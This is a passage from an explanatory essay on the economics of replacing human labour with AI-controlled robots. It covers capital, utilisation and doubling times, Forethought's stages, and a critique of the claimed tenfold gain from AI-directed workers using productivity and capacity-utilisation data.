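# From human labour to robot labour: the stages, the capital required and how the build-up could start

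## What the transition is and the economic terms it needs

In the transition from human to robot labour, machines controlled by artificial intelligence (AI) would take over the physical work of an economy, such as mining, manufacturing, building, transport and repair. The transition interests economists and AI researchers because an economy cannot manufacture people, but if it could manufacture robots to do their work, it might grow much faster than any economy has so far. Much of the literature assumes full automation and examines what would follow, so it does not describe what machines do in 2026.

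The practical problem is a shortage of machines. If software that could run any robot as well as a skilled person runs their own body appeared tomorrow, it would have few robots to run. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) considers almost this case, the sudden arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost), and notes that the factories and machines for automated production do not yet exist. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, including more than 600,000 installed that year. A later count from the International Federation of Robotics (2026) gives 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for about every 66. South Korea, the most automated country, has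 about one for every nine.

Most of these machines also could not take over just any job. An industrial robot is, by the standard definition, a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes of movement. In practice, it is usually an arm bolted to one spot. Humanoid robots fit workplaces designed for people, but fewer than 100,000 had been built by May 2025, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

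### The terms, in one small factory

A hypothetical factory makes lathes, which shape a piece of metal by spinning it against a cutting tool. The factory has ten machine tools and ten machinists, and its building and equipment cost $4 million.

A *task* is one piece of the work, such as loading a steel bar, measuring a cut or finding out why a bearing runs hot. The machinist's job is made up of many such tasks. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as human as long as any of its tasks still needs a person. A robot that does nine in ten of the machinist's tasks may therefore not replace the machinist, unless the firm can regroup the tasks.

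*Labour* is the work the machinists do. *Capital* is the durable things they do it with: the building, the machine tools, the crane and the computers. Money in the firm's bank account is not capital in this sense, because the machinists don't use it as equipment. *Capital goods* are newly made items of capital, as opposed to goods that people consume. The lathes the factory makes are capital goods because other factories buy them for production. If it made kettles for households instead, its output would be consumer goods, but its own machine tools would still be capital.

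*Utilisation* is the share of equipment's available hours or capacity that is actually used. The machinists work 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the machine tools' utilisation is about 24 per cent.

After paying for steel, parts and power, the factory adds $1.8 million of value a year, and $800,000 of that goes on wages. The remaining surplus of $1 million a year would cover the cost of the building and equipment in four years, which is their *payback time*. *Doubling time* is how long a stated quantity takes to double. The quantity must be stated because robots, capital and output can double at different rates. If the owners spent all of the surplus each year on more equipment of the same kind, staffed it and sold what it made, the factory's capital would grow by 25 per cent a year and double in ln 2 / ln 1.25, or about 3.1 years, ignoring wear. That is shorter than the payback time because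 the added machines also earn money.

Payback time and doubling time can also differ because of outside investment and delivery delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), point out that robots would attract a lot of outside investment if they paid for themselves quickly. The stock of robots could then grow faster than its own earnings allow, up to the rate at which factories can build them. But if a new machine takes two years to arrive, a payback time of six months does not make the stock double in six months.

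### Why labour limits growth today

The factory's three-year doubling depends on finding ten more machinists, then twenty, then forty. If there are none to hire, an eleventh machine tool adds almost nothing, since the ten already on the floor stand idle for three-quarters of the week. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example that a third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands. Economists call such inputs complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, gives farming as the extreme case in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Farming would probably lose well over 90 per cent of its yield without machines, and all of it without people to operate them.

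There is decent evidence that whole economies behave like the factory. Trammell cites a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. The richest economies have also grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. If machines could already multiply without extra workers, each improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate.

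The economist Thomas Piketty, by contrast, thinks capital has always substituted easily for labour. He points to Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was unusually scarce relative to output, yet the share of income going to its owners fell. If capital were hard to substitute for labour, scarcity should have raised that share. Trammell offers heavy regulation of capital in those decades as one of several possible explanations. According to the essay, a first doubling of the capital stock might also reduce the usefulness of each machine only slightly, with the shortage of workers having a larger effect after that. So an economy would probably reach the limit gradually.

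Modern economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital. Binder explains this by the same limit, because new factories would have nobody to staff them. This can only be part of the explanation, since people also like consuming. Removing the limit would make heavy investment worthwhile, but people would still have to choose to invest more and consume less.

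### What changes if workers can be manufactured

If the lathe factory replaces its machinists with ten robots at an assumed $100,000 each, its capital rises to $5 million and it keeps the $800,000 it paid in wages. The payback time falls from four years to under three, even on the same forty-hour week, if we ignore the robots' power and repairs. The bigger change is that the worker is now a capital good, so another factory makes the next ten machinists and the twenty after that.

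Edhan and Hellman call this *artificial labour*, and describe it as labour-like in production and capital-like in accumulation. In their model, capital combines with a blend of human and artificial labour:

$$M = \left[(1-\beta)\,a^{\theta}L^{\rho} + \beta\,\Lambda^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

*L* is human labour and Λ is artificial labour. The share of tasks that machines perform is β, and *a* to the power θ measures how much AI raises people's productivity in the tasks they keep. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, governs how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. When β is 0, people supply all the labour, however many machines the economy accumulates. If β reaches 1, *M* equals Λ, and investment can increase it like any other stock.

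The cases in between assume that no human task is a strict bottleneck. With ρ between 0 and 1, *M* grows without limit as Λ grows, even if people still do half the tasks and the number of people never changes. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* assumes instead that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, meaning that unlimited output requires either an unlimited amount of the task or an unlimited rise in the value of doing a little more of it. Human work then persists if automating these tasks requires too much of the available computing power. If computing power is unlimited, human work persists only if at least one essential physical task would take infinite computing power to automate. Neither model establishes whether such tasks exist, which depends on what robots turn out to be able to do.

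Edhan and Hellman also distinguish machines' technical ability to make more machines from the ability to pay for them. Part of today's investment comes from savings out of wages, and automation may shrink wages before robots and their owners generate enough savings to fund further automation on their own. They use *breakaway* to mean the point at which income from capital and artificial labour covers the cost of further automation, so an economy could have robots that build robots without having reached breakaway.

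### Three stages, and why physical work comes second

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought, divide the transition into three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work, but AI plans it, monitors it through cameras and microphones, and corrects it in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots and other machines take over the physical work, and fully autonomous factories build more robots and more factories. A whole set of factories reproduces itself, with each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines; a single robot that copies itself is much less plausible. In the third, nanotechnology, very small machines build a wide range of structures, on the reasoning that small things are quicker to make, as bacteria multiply faster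 than large animals.

Davidson and Hadshar call the text "a rough research note" and say they have less confidence in its methods and conclusions. Davidson and MacAskill still kept the order of its stages in a January 2026 podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, but renamed the later ones autonomous replicators and atomically precise manufacturing. This account stops before nanotechnology because nobody has built the machines it depends on, so there are no prices or production records to check claims against.

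Forethought gives three reasons why physical automation should follow cognitive automation. Cognitive tasks are less varied than physical ones, especially in fields such as AI research. They also leave far more data, in documents, meeting notes and possibly screen recordings, while data on physical work is expensive to gather. And they take place entirely inside computers, away from the frictions of the physical world. The first stage then comes before the second because it requires only better machine thinking and uses bodies that already exist.

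The note also argues that physical automation will proceed more slowly once it has begun. One argument is based on rates of improvement. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, compared with perhaps every one to four years for robots. This is weak support, since at the fast end of that range robots would improve as quickly as algorithms and faster than chips. A better argument is that robots take longer to produce in large numbers. A developer can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as its training ends, but even after the first perfect humanoid robot, it would take years of building factories to make millions of them.

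Binder gives a reason to think AI's skill at physical work will lag its skill at office work by less than Forethought expects. An AI that could do every remote job would need real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and with those it could also operate machinery. On this view, the software for both kinds of work would arrive together, and people would keep physical jobs for a while only because the machines had not yet been built. There would still be a first stage, but it might be short.

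The stages would overlap. In a single year, the lathe factory might have machinists with earpieces, a new night shift, and two robots loading steel bars. Factories already mix people with specialised robots, and Forethought expects the human share of physical work to shrink gradually, until people do only the tasks where they have a strong comparative advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots. Existing factories could switch to making robots before anyone builds new factories.

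### Four thresholds

A claim that robots are about to replace workers can refer to four different events, and years or decades may separate them.

The earliest stage is a robot that can do a job at all, such as running a lathe competently for an afternoon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about what stands in the way. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, points to the difficulty of matching the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control of force. Cotra thinks robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do.

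Making a robot that does a job more cheaply than a person is much harder than making one that can do the job. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. It could pass any demonstration and still cost more than a machinist for the same work. The robot also has to compete with simpler machines. If a cheap fixed arm can do 90 per cent of a task, a firm may prefer the arm plus a person who sets a box of parts beside it. Lee's real example is Starship, whose sidewalk robots seemed to work well and to be about to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere.

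Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. The stock of industrial robots took about seven years to double to its present 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and at that pace it would take about thirty more years to reach 100 million. So even Lee, the sceptic of the pair, assumes that production would speed up a great deal.

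The last threshold is a population of robots that reproduces without people. In January 2026, Cotra defined it in Planned Obsolescence as AI systems together with the chips, power plants, mines and robots that would let them go on making copies of themselves if every human died. Reaching it depends on closure, the degree to which a production system can make everything it needs. It also depends on what has been deployed. If people were still maintaining the power stations when they died, AI systems capable of doing that work might fail before they had built the robots for it. The first self-sustaining system would not need to be efficient. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses the word *adequacy* for the point at which machines alone can barely keep some output going in a sector. Estimates that an automated economy could double its output or its robots in about a year depend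 on much more than adequacy.

Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty. They are closer on a weaker milestone, a society that AI runs by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, which Lee thinks could be possible a decade or more earlier. Cotra suggested that a thousand such people might be enough. Lee's figure was tens of millions, because someone has to be on site wherever a machine fails, such as at a mine in Chile.

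## Raising output with human workers directed by AI

The first stage, AI-directed human labour, could begin before anyone builds more robots. But the evidence on workers, plants and machines suggests that, without more equipment, this stage would perhaps double output, a much smaller rise than Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold.

### How the direction would work

Forethought expects AI direction to raise the output of single workers, whole plants and large projects. In the lathe factory, a machinist might wear a headset that sends pictures and sound to an AI system. If the sound of the cut suggested that the tool was vibrating, the system would tell the machinist to feed the bar more slowly, then check the sound again. A novice would get the advice an experienced colleague might have given, when it was needed.

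Recordings from all ten machinists would also reveal problems that no single machinist could see. For example, each might lose half an hour a day because two deliveries arrive together and the factory has only one crane. Moving one delivery to the afternoon would cost almost nothing. Forethought expects AI to find such improvements across entire industries as well as in single factories.

The third gain comes from coordination. If the owners put up a second building, the electricians have to wait for the walls, and the walls have to wait for the concrete. When the concrete comes a day late, a human manager might spend that day on the phone, while an AI system that tracks every crew could send the electricians to another site within minutes.

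In all these cases, AI provides information that people lack, such as what to do next or who is free. It does not make workers' hands steadier or their machines faster. The gain therefore depends on how much output firms lose today because of missing information and poor planning.

Some firms already direct physical work by computer. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how Amazon tracks warehouse labour by combining productivity metrics, electronic devices, and barcodes on products and workers' badges. Other companies try to copy Amazon's methods. Warehouses that work this way have probably already had part of the increase in output that AI direction could bring, although tracking a worker's pace is easier than teaching them a skill.

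### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Forethought multiplies three guesses to reach its figure. Better guidance would make each worker about twice as productive, better-run organisations would produce about three times as much, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to "about 10X".

Multiplying the gains assumes that they are independent, but the first two overlap. A well-run firm is productive partly because it hires and trains good workers, so the gap between firms already includes some of the gap between workers. Elsewhere in the same note, Forethought uses a more cautious factor of two to four to estimate how much AI could speed up the growth of factories and robots, because the full factor of six from better workers and better firms "seems aggressive" given how long factories take to build.

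### Could every worker match the best?

The estimated doubling of output per worker is based mainly on studies of people doing the same job in the same firm. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a standard deviation in performance equalled about 20 per cent of the average worker's output. If performance follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 740, produces 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9 times. Forethought also notes that American labourers earn from $13 to $26 an hour, but pay is weaker evidence because it varies with the local cost of living and the employer as well as with skill.

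Worker productivity may not follow a bell curve. If a few people produced ten times the average, copying their methods would raise output far more than twofold. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) lists conditions that produce such extreme differences, including output with no upper limit, complex and autonomous work, and markets in which early success brings more success. An author can write a book once and sell it a million times, whereas a bricklayer has to lay every wall, so the bell curve is a fair guess for most manual jobs. It may fail for repair work, where one correct diagnosis can restart a whole production line.

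A harder problem for Forethought's premise is that the best workers may be better for reasons that instructions can't pass on. An AI system can tell everyone which cut to make first, but it can't give them quick reflexes or strong backs. The premise holds only if instructions can pass on nearly all of the difference between the best workers and the rest, or if AI finds methods that even the best workers don't use.

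Taxi driving is an unusually direct test because drivers do a physical job while an AI system tells them where to go. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied 520 drivers in Yokohama, Japan. For 29 days in December 2019, a technology company gave the drivers free use of an application that suggested routes where it predicted they would find customers. Drivers chose when to switch it on.

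The application cut the time drivers spent searching for a customer by about 5 per cent on average and by 7 per cent for less skilled drivers. It had no measurable effect on the most skilled, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by about 14 per cent. Searches averaged 15.6 minutes with the application on and 11.7 minutes with it off, because drivers turned to it when customers were scarce. To correct for this, Kanazawa and colleagues compared searches by the same driver and adjusted for the district, the date and the hour. They got similar results from a second method, which relied on drivers being more likely to switch the application on after a passenger had taken them somewhere unfamiliar.

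The guidance pulled weaker workers towards the level of stronger ones, as Forethought predicts, but the gain was small. Searching took up about 58 per cent of the drivers' working time, so cutting search time by 5 per cent saved them about 3 per cent of their working day. The city as a whole might gain less, because some of the passengers they found sooner would otherwise have taken another taxi.

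The application was also a narrow tool from 2019 that could not watch a driver work or explain a mistake. AI systems in 2026 could give far better advice on far more of the job, so the 3 per cent is a poor guide to the most they could achieve. Still, closing a seventh of a skill gap is far short of raising everyone to the level of the best worker in 740.

We can learn little about manual work from most trials of newer AI systems. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers randomised trials of generative AI, which writes text and code. Participants included consultants, web developers and customer service agents, and the trials measured how quickly they finished a task or how good the result was. A machinist who receives good instructions from AI still has to cut the steel, whereas a good draft from a chatbot is already most of a consultant's finished product.

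### Whether workers would follow the instructions

In Yokohama, 61 per cent of the drivers never switched the application on, and it was running in only 5 per cent of searches. A 5 per cent saving on those searches reduces total search time by about a quarter of one per cent. In a 2025 University of Tokyo press release, the researchers suggested that some drivers may have been reluctant to take up new technology.

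An employer could make such a tool compulsory, and in warehouses and on ride-hailing platforms many workers have little choice. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025), a review of research on software that assigns, evaluates and rewards work, found that some workers like the apparent objectivity, but many feel they have less control and are less sure what their employer expects. Some of the Amazon workers Cheon and Erickson studied resisted the metrics. A worker who does only what the metric counts, or gets the scanner to record work they haven't done, can raise measured productivity without raising output.

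Experiments have given conflicting results on whether AI managers make people work harder or less hard. One of the more realistic, *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), put participants in a simulated factory inside the video game Minecraft. They repeatedly had ten minutes to craft an iron pickaxe, and after each attempt a manager evaluated them and set their wage. People under AI management accepted lower pay without losing motivation. This is evidence that workers would not simply give up under AI managers, but the participants were sitting at keyboards, so the result may not hold for physically demanding work.

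Injuries and resignations matter more in real physical work. If an AI system doubles the pace of lifting and a tenth of the workers are soon off with strained backs, the firm gains less than it appeared to in the first week. A system that watches how people lift could also prevent injuries, depending on what the employer tells it to aim for. Measuring the lasting effect on output would take a trial that ran for a year or more and counted the output of everyone who started, including those who left. A 29-day taxi trial and a video game can't show that effect.

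### Why some plants produce more than others

The largest of Forethought's three factors, the threefold gain from better-run organisations, comes from three papers on differences between firms. Depending on the paper, a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar chose two standard deviations instead of three because AI could quickly improve planning but could do much less to improve a firm's equipment without advanced robots.

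This adjustment does not allow enough for differences in equipment. Suppose a second lathe factory also employs ten machinists, but has twice as many machine tools and produces 50 per cent more lathes per worker. Its machinists and managers may be no better than those at the first factory. AI could not raise the first factory's output to the same level without ten more machine tools.

Economists therefore also calculate *total factor productivity*, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersion in Dispersion*, set out how US government statisticians do this for individual plants:

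$$\ln TFP = \ln Q - \alpha_K \ln K - \alpha_L \ln H - \alpha_M \ln M - \alpha_E \ln E$$

*Q* is the plant's output, *K* its capital, *H* the hours people work, *M* its materials and *E* its energy. Each α is the corresponding input's share of the industry's total costs. If a plant doubles every input and its output doubles, its total factor productivity stays the same.

Plants differ much less in output per unit of all inputs than in output per hour of work. *A Joint Project*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, uses 2021 figures for 86 manufacturing industries to compare a plant that ranks above three-quarters of its industry with one that ranks above only a quarter. In the average industry, the higher plant makes about 2.6 times as much per hour, but only about 1.7 times as much per unit of all inputs. Much of the gap in hourly output therefore comes from having more machines and materials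 per worker rather than from better work.

The remaining gap reflects more than management. Location, plant size and plant age explain little of it, but prices are harder to rule out. Statisticians usually know what a plant earned but not how many items it made, so they divide its revenue by a price index for the whole industry. If two factories make the same number of identical lathes and one charges 20 per cent more because of its brand, it will appear to make 20 per cent more lathes than the other. AI could not give every factory this advantage, because it consists of charging more than the others.

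Differences in skill might also explain the gap, since a plant staffed by experienced toolmakers should be more productive than one staffed by trainees. Blackwood, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Job Tasks, Worker Skills, and Productivity* by linking plants' productivity to their workers' occupations. Adjusting hours with a single index of skill barely narrowed the gap. When they allowed the effects of occupations and tasks to vary between industries and to be stronger at the extremes, they accounted for a substantial share of it. Their analysis does not establish cause and effect, but it suggests that productive plants often do a different mix of work. Giving the same machinists better instructions would not turn a plant that mostly assembles parts into one that mostly designs them.

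### How much of the gap AI could close

Binder uses the same government data as Forethought but finds a far smaller gain. Binder estimates that a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry gets roughly 50 per cent more output from its inputs than the average plant, and that AI could close about a third of that gap.

The 50 per cent figure is rounded up from about 42 per cent. When large plants count for more than small ones, the productivity gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles averages about 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, so the better plant is about 2.2 times as productive. Without the weighting the ratio is nearly 2.9, according to Blackwood and colleagues, because small plants vary more. Half of the 0.8 gap lies between the median plant and the 90th percentile. Very productive plants pull the average about 0.05 above the median, so the plant at the 90th percentile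 is 0.35 above average and produces about 42 per cent more from the same inputs.

Closing a third of a gap of 0.35 raises output by about 12 per cent. For industries outside manufacturing, where the data are thinner, Binder assumes 10 per cent. If the target is instead two standard deviations above the middle plant, as in Forethought, the same data give a gap of 1.9 times, near the bottom of Forethought's range. Closing a third of that gap would raise output by a little over 20 per cent. Forethought's higher target therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement, most of which is about whether AI could close the whole gap.

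The "third" comes from *What Drives Differences in Management Practices* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019), which uses a compulsory survey, conducted with the US Census Bureau, of about 35,000 manufacturing plants in each of 2010 and 2015. Sixteen questions covered how a plant monitored production, set targets, and rewarded or dismissed people. Each plant received a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.615, and more than a quarter of plants scored below 0.5. Differences in management, spending on research and information technology, and workers' education together accounted for 44 per cent of the spread in output per worker between firms, but only 32.5 per cent of the spread in total factor productivity. Binder argues that advanced AI could substitute for all four.

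Management alone accounted for 18 per cent of the spread in total factor productivity. An AI system that directs people through headsets mostly substitutes for management, so a plant that has spent little on research for twenty years would not catch up as soon as it adopted one.

In the survey, the apparent benefit of good management also shrinks once equipment and other inputs are taken into account. Across all plants, a management score 0.1 higher went with 14.5 per cent more output per worker. At that rate, going from the average score to a perfect 1 would imply a gain of almost 70 per cent. But well-managed plants also have more machines, more materials and more educated workers. After Bloom and colleagues adjusted for these and for industry, going from average to perfect corresponded to a gain of only about 8 per cent.

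That figure is probably too low, because the scores are inaccurate. The Census Bureau accidentally sent reminders to some plants that had already replied, and at about 500 of them a second manager filled in the survey. Comparing the two sets of answers showed that around half of the variation in scores was error, which makes the link with productivity look about half as strong as it is. Correcting for this raises the 8 per cent to roughly 17 per cent.

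Bloom and colleagues also note that about half of the measured variation between firms in total factor productivity may be error, in which case their four factors could explain about two-thirds of the true variation. The share is larger because the true gap between firms is smaller. The amount of output the factors account for stays the same, so the correction does not mean AI could raise output by twice as much.

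A survey cannot prove that good management raises productivity, since successful plants may simply be able to afford better managers. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Bloom and co-authors, tested for causation with an experiment in Indian textile plants. Consultants spent a month assessing each plant, then four more months helping a randomly chosen group adopt practices such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines on a schedule. Productivity in that group rose by 17 per cent in the first year, thanks to better quality, smoother operation and smaller stocks.

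The Indian result is good evidence that firms can miss large gains through ignorance, and that outsiders can supply the missing knowledge. But the plants studied lacked many basic practices, so the average American factory may have less to gain. Advanced AI would give better advice than human consultants and would be permanently available. It might also invent ways of organising a factory that no firm has tried, and comparisons between existing plants cannot show the upper limit of the gains from these. A threefold gain would have to come mostly from such inventions, because copying good existing plants yields closer to 10 or 20 per cent.

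### Office workers in manual jobs

For its last factor, Forethought assumes that AI takes over office work and many office workers move to manual jobs. Doubling the manual workforce requires one newcomer for every existing manual worker. A rich country with more office workers than manual workers has enough people in principle, but the world as a whole does not, because manual workers far outnumber office workers in poorer countries. Many people in those countries work on small farms, and tractors could free some of them for factory jobs, but the tractors would have to be built first.

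AI guidance would make the move easier. The taxi study suggests that guidance helps less skilled workers most, and a former accountant would be less skilled at building work for some time. The same system that alerts an experienced machinist to a vibrating tool could show a beginner how to clamp the bar. Forethought suggests that pay could become more equal, because guidance would make workers easier to replace with one another.

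It is less clear whether people would want the jobs. Some would be too old or unwell for heavy work, and others would live too far away. Some might prefer to live on savings, a pension or public benefits. Higher wages would attract more people, and Forethought thinks wages for physical work might rise, though an influx of workers would push them down. Newcomers would also lower the average skill level, so it might be hard to double the workforce and output per worker at the same time.

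### Twice the workers with the same machines

Suppose all the workers arrive anyway. The lathe factory then has twenty machinists and still has ten machine tools. A common formula for output is:

$$Y = A\,K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$$

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* measures how well the economy uses both. The exponent on labour, 0.6, is labour's share of income. If labour doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. To get ten times the output by adding only labour, the economy would need about 46 times as much labour.

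This formula is probably too kind to extra workers, because it assumes that they can stand in for machines fairly easily. The estimates that Trammell cites suggest that they can't. A stricter version, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, is:

$$Y = \frac{A}{0.4/K + 0.6/L}$$

Doubling labour now raises output by a factor of about 1.4. With the same machines and no other improvement, adding workers could raise output by a factor of at most 2.5, however many were added. The main way around this limit is to have the added workers work at night, when most machines are idle.

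The table applies both formulas under different assumptions, with the stock of machines unchanged. The last row uses the 3 per cent saving in the taxi drivers' time and Binder's 12 per cent gain for better-run plants, which is the extra output from the same workers, machines and materials. If materials make up about half of a plant's costs and suppliers can deliver more of them as output grows, that gain lets the same workers and machines produce about 25 per cent more.

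| Assumption | Output, standard formula | Output, stricter formula |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many workers | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| Twice as many workers, each twice as productive | 2.3x | 1.8x |
| The same, with organisations three times as productive (Forethought's premises) | 6.9x | 5.5x |
| Twice as many workers, each 3% more productive, in plants run 25% better | 1.9x | 1.8x |

Even if all three of Forethought's premises hold, the existing machines would limit output to well under ten times its current level. With gains as large as those measured so far, output roughly doubles, and most of the increase comes from the extra workers. AI in 2026 can do much more than the taxi application or a team of consultants, so the true figure may lie between the last two rows. It depends mainly on how much better AI could organise a factory than the best managers do now, which nobody has tested.

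All these figures depend on supplies of materials and energy keeping pace with output. Bloom and colleagues estimate that a plant with 10 per cent more materials per worker produces about 5 per cent more. Their estimates also imply that doubling the hours worked, with no extra machines or materials, would raise output by only about 30 per cent. Even that is optimistic for a lathe factory, which can make more lathes from the same steel only by wasting less. If careful guidance cuts its waste from 15 per cent of its steel to 5 per cent, it can make about 12 per cent more lathes before it needs more steel.

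Tenfold output would need close to ten times the steel, copper, cement and electricity, minus whatever firms could save by wasting less or changing their designs. Better direction would also help mines and steelworks, but a blast furnace that already runs day and night has little spare capacity, and a power station's turbines limit its output however well people run them. Davidson and Hadshar point out that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved their mining. Those adjustments required new equipment and usually took years. AI-directed workers could build that equipment, and they would probably raise later output more by building power stations, mines and machine tools than by making consumer goods. But output would then grow only as fast as they could finish the construction.

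## Running existing equipment longer and converting existing factories

Until new power stations, mines and machine tools are ready, an economy can get more out of its existing equipment by running it for more hours a week or by converting it to make something else. Longer hours could greatly raise the output of factories that cut, weld and assemble, but not of the furnaces and refineries that supply them. Conversion could produce the first large robot factories within about a year of a decision to build them. However, the best-known estimate, that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year, is probably about ten times too high.

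### Four levels of utilisation

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) distinguishes four levels at which the same equipment could run. The table applies them to the lathe factory, with invented figures for a slow quarter in which orders fill only 32 of the machinists' 40 hours.

| Level | Definition | Lathe factory: hours of cutting a week |
|---|---|---|
| Current | What plants actually do, according to surveys | 32 |
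| Full production | No idle machines during the hours people already work | 40 |
| Emergency | Crews work day and night all week, with realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling | 140 |
| 168 hours a week | Every machine runs every hour, with no stops | 168 |

The lathe factory needs only more orders and steel to reach full production, but it needs more people to reach the emergency level. Keeping ten machine tools staffed all week takes 42 machinists working 40 hours each, and even the doubled workforce that Forethought imagines would cover only 80 of the week's 168 hours. Robots would remove this staffing limit. Binder expects a fully automated economy to run between the emergency level and 168 hours a week, because robots could change tools and make repairs faster than human crews, but cutting tools would still wear out and hot machines would still have to cool.

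Binder's full-production and emergency figures for manufacturing come from a voluntary quarterly survey by the U.S. Census Bureau. The bureau's *Methodology* puts the sample at about 7,500 plants, of which 40 to 45 per cent reply. Each plant reports the value of what it made, what it could make at full production, and what it could make in a national emergency. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the American military, helps pay for the survey because it wants to know whether industry could meet demand in a crisis.

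The answers are managers' estimates of something most of them have never tried, and they may be too high for plants with several products. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs* tell such plants to base their full and emergency figures on their most expensive product, so some of the apparent spare capacity may come from assuming a switch to more expensive goods.

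Even so, managers seem to think that round-the-clock work would add much less than the lathe factory's figures suggest. Binder's estimate of the fastest possible growth rate rises by only about a tenth between full production and the emergency level, then by about 60 per cent between the emergency level and 168 hours a week. The second increase is calculated from the number of hours in a week, so a large part of the possible gain depends on hours that plant managers do not expect to be able to use. They might be too cautious because they are picturing human crews, but they might also know about ovens, paint lines and suppliers that would limit the plant's output.

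### How much spare capacity the official figures show

The most quoted utilisation statistic uses a narrower definition of capacity. The notes to *Capacity Utilization* (2026) on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, define capacity as the most a plant can keep producing on a realistic work schedule. If one shift a day is realistic for the lathe factory, it can run at 100 per cent of capacity while its machines are idle for three-quarters of the week.

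The table gives the rates for September 2026 from the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). The last column shows how much output would rise if each group reached 100 per cent.

| | September 2026 | Average, 1972–2025 | Extra output at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 75.9% | 78.2% | 32% |
| Mining | 87.5% | 85.2% | 14% |
| Electric and gas utilities | 73.8% | 84.0% | 36% |
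| *By stage of production* | | | |
| Crude products | 84.0% | 84.5% | 19% |
| Primary and semi-finished products | 77.2% | 80.1% | 30% |
| Finished products | 73.7% | 76.6% | 36% |

A whole sector is unlikely to reach 100 per cent of capacity, because some plants always lack orders, parts or a working machine. American manufacturing reached about 85 per cent at its high points in 1988–89 and 1994–95. Returning to that level would raise its output by about 13 per cent. Mining is already within about a percentage point of its 1994–95 high, so American mines could add almost no output without new equipment or a different way of working.

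Spare capacity therefore shrinks as we move from finished goods back towards raw materials, but not everywhere. In China, manufacturers used 73.5 per cent of their capacity, mines 69.1 per cent and coal producers 61.2 per cent, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026).

Power companies appear to have the most spare capacity, but they need much of it for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings of the year. This suits night shifts quite well, since they use power when demand is low. The spare capacity is also shrinking, as American utilities' output rose by 8.7 per cent in the year to September while their capacity grew by 3.1 per cent. One month's figures can mislead, though, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Industrial Production Falls 0.4% Despite Factory Gains* (2026) reports that utilities' output fell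 again in October, when utilisation across industry was 76.4 per cent.

Measured in hours, manufacturing has far more spare capacity. *Using the Survey of Plant Capacity to Measure Capital Utilization* (2011) found that, by some measures, equipment in American factories runs for as little as 55 of the week's 168 hours. If that were still true and materials were unlimited, running the equipment every hour would triple output. If it stopped for 28 hours a week, as in the lathe factory, output would still be about two and a half times as high as it is now.

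### Which plants have hours to spare

A lathe factory can shut on Friday evening and start again on Monday at almost no cost. Most plants that do machining, sewing, welding or assembly can do the same, and they change their output largely by adding or dropping shifts. Their idle nights and weekends are the main source of unused machine time in manufacturing.

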